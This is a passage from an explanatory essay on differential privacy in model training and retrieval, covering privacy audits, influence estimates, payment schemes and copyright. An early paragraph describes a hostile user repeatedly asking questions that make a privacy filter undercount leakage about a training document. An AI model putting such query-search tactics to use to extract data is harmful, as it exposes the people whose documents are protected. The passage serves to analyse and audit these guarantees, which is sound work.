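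The earlier document raised the chance of "yes" from 0.50 to 0.60, a loss of 0.0408 at order 2. If the estimate puts the new chance at 0.51, the recorded loss is only 0.0004, about a hundred times too small. With a budget of 1, the filter would allow the question 2,500 times, for a true total loss of about 102.

Ordinary users might never ask this question, so the estimate could look excellent in tests. A hostile user can search for questions that make the model reveal more than the filter counts, then repeat them. Tests against randomly removed data don't measure how the estimate performs against such a user.

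Adding Gunn's maximum error to each estimate in a filter wouldn't solve this, because the theorem applies to each question separately and allows a small chance of failure. It doesn't directly cover a user who chooses questions after learning how the system responds. The estimates also depend on the rest of the training set, so using them to drop documents would cause the same leak as in the example of Ann and Bob's incomes.

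### Attacks give a lower limit

Someone who wants to know how loose a guarantee is can attack the system. In a privacy audit, a tester trains models with and without a record, tries to tell them apart from their outputs, and works out the smallest $\varepsilon$ that could explain the success rate. If the tester correctly detects the record at a rate TPR and falsely detects it at a rate FPR, rearranging the DP inequality gives

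$$\varepsilon \ge \log \frac{\mathrm{TPR} - \delta}{\mathrm{FPR}}.$$

For example, if $\delta = 0$, a tester who reports that the record is present 60% of the time when it is and 10% of the time when it isn't has shown that $\varepsilon$ is at least log 6, or about 1.8. If the proven guarantee is $\varepsilon = 8$, the smallest valid $\varepsilon$ lies between 1.8 and 8. A stronger attack could raise the lower limit, and a better proof could reduce the upper one.

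The guaranteed upper bound on $\varepsilon$ can be far higher than the lower bound implied by an attack. Boenisch and colleagues' attack on image classifiers scored 0.537 on examples with a guarantee of $\varepsilon = 10$. If we treat this score as an AUC and ignore $\delta$ and sampling error, Zhang's formula implies only that $\varepsilon$ is at least 0.15. We can't tell from these two numbers whether the examples were well protected or the attack was weak.

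Audits can't establish a very high $\varepsilon$ without a huge number of trials. Suppose a tester correctly distinguishes 1,000 models trained with a record from 1,000 trained without it. The true error rates could still be as high as about 0.3%, so the test shows only that $\varepsilon$ is at least about 5.8, even if the system reveals the record every time.

The attack also has to test the change the guarantee covers. Zhang notes that two of the five private retrieval systems in the survey define neighbours by replacing a document. An attack that compares a document's presence with its absence doesn't directly test those systems' guarantees.

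Careful retraining gives a lower limit on influence in the same way. If it shows that an example changes the chance of some answer by 30 percentage points, any correctly proven $\varepsilon$ for that training procedure must be at least about 0.62, ignoring the allowance $\delta$. An influence function can't provide such a limit, because its estimate may be too high.

### When the worst case matters

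The main argument for worst-case bounds is that users of a deployed model choose the questions. An estimate of influence tested on ordinary prompts may miss the one prompt that reveals a document, and a determined user has many chances to find it. This is why Dwork and Feldman's definition of private prediction covers every way of choosing questions.

An average over all examples can also hide the records that most need protection. Suppose an attack identifies 1% of the training records with certainty and learns nothing about the others. Its AUC is about 0.505, close to the 0.5 expected from random guessing. Rare examples often have unusually large effects, as Feldman and Zhang's image pairs show, and an average would hide those effects.

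Critics reply that a bound covering every possible dataset, record and question gives too little information about the system in use. Yu and colleagues argue that people may care more about the deployed model, and their output-specific accounting follows the training run that produced it. Zhang's point about $\varepsilon = 10$ also weakens the case for these bounds, because a guarantee at that level hardly restricts the attacker it is meant to stop.

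Defenders of the worst-case bound have the stronger case when someone must promise that no user will ever extract much about a document. But such a promise needs a small $\varepsilon$, and it doesn't help decide who deserves credit or blame for an existing answer.

### Credit and payment

Paying contributors according to their privacy losses would often reward the wrong ones. A scheme based on MURAG's ledger, for example, would pay as much for an unread document as for one that supplied the answer.

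A strong privacy guarantee also makes individual payments hard to justify. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, no document can change the chance of any answer by more than five percentage points. By the $1/\sigma^2$ rule, measuring this effect to within one point would take about 10,000 training runs per document. The collection as a whole may still be essential to the model, so a provider might reasonably pay for access to the data without dividing credit for each answer among documents.

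The Shapley value, a method from game theory, does divide the total. It credits each contributor with the average improvement they make when they join a random group of the others. Two identical documents would each receive half the credit for what they add, so someone who uploaded a copy of another person's document could take half of that person's payment. *GRASP* (2026) notes that exact calculations require too much computation for routine use in a language model's initial training, and proposes an approximation that requires less.

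### Can differential privacy settle copyright claims?

Suppose a model writes a passage that closely resembles one from a novel in its training data. Under US law, a person who independently wrote the same passage wouldn't have infringed the novel's copyright. DP with a small $\varepsilon$ could support a similar defence, because the model would have been almost as likely to write the passage without training on that copy of the novel.

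*Blameless Users in a Clean Room* makes part of this argument precise by proving that DP protects users from accidental copying if their behavior would be unlikely to produce a copy without access to the work. The proof requires the training data to contain no duplicates of protected works. This condition is hard to meet because reviews, quotations and pirated copies can repeat the same passages.

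DP is also stricter than copyright in some ways. Copyright protects an author's expression but not the underlying facts and ideas. DP limits the effect of all three, so a model could violate a DP guarantee by learning a fact that the developer was legally free to use. And DP doesn't address whether the developer was allowed to copy the novel for training.

A large $\varepsilon$ doesn't show that copying happened, so a rights holder who wants to prove copying needs other evidence. Gunn imagines an artist whose pictures were in a model's training data, and a new image that seems related to them. A reliable attribution method could estimate how likely the model would be to produce that image if it had been trained without the artist's work. If the image would have been much less likely without the work than with it, the artist would have evidence that the resemblance wasn't a coincidence. A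 court would still have to decide whether the model had taken protected expression or only the artist's general style, which copyright doesn't protect.
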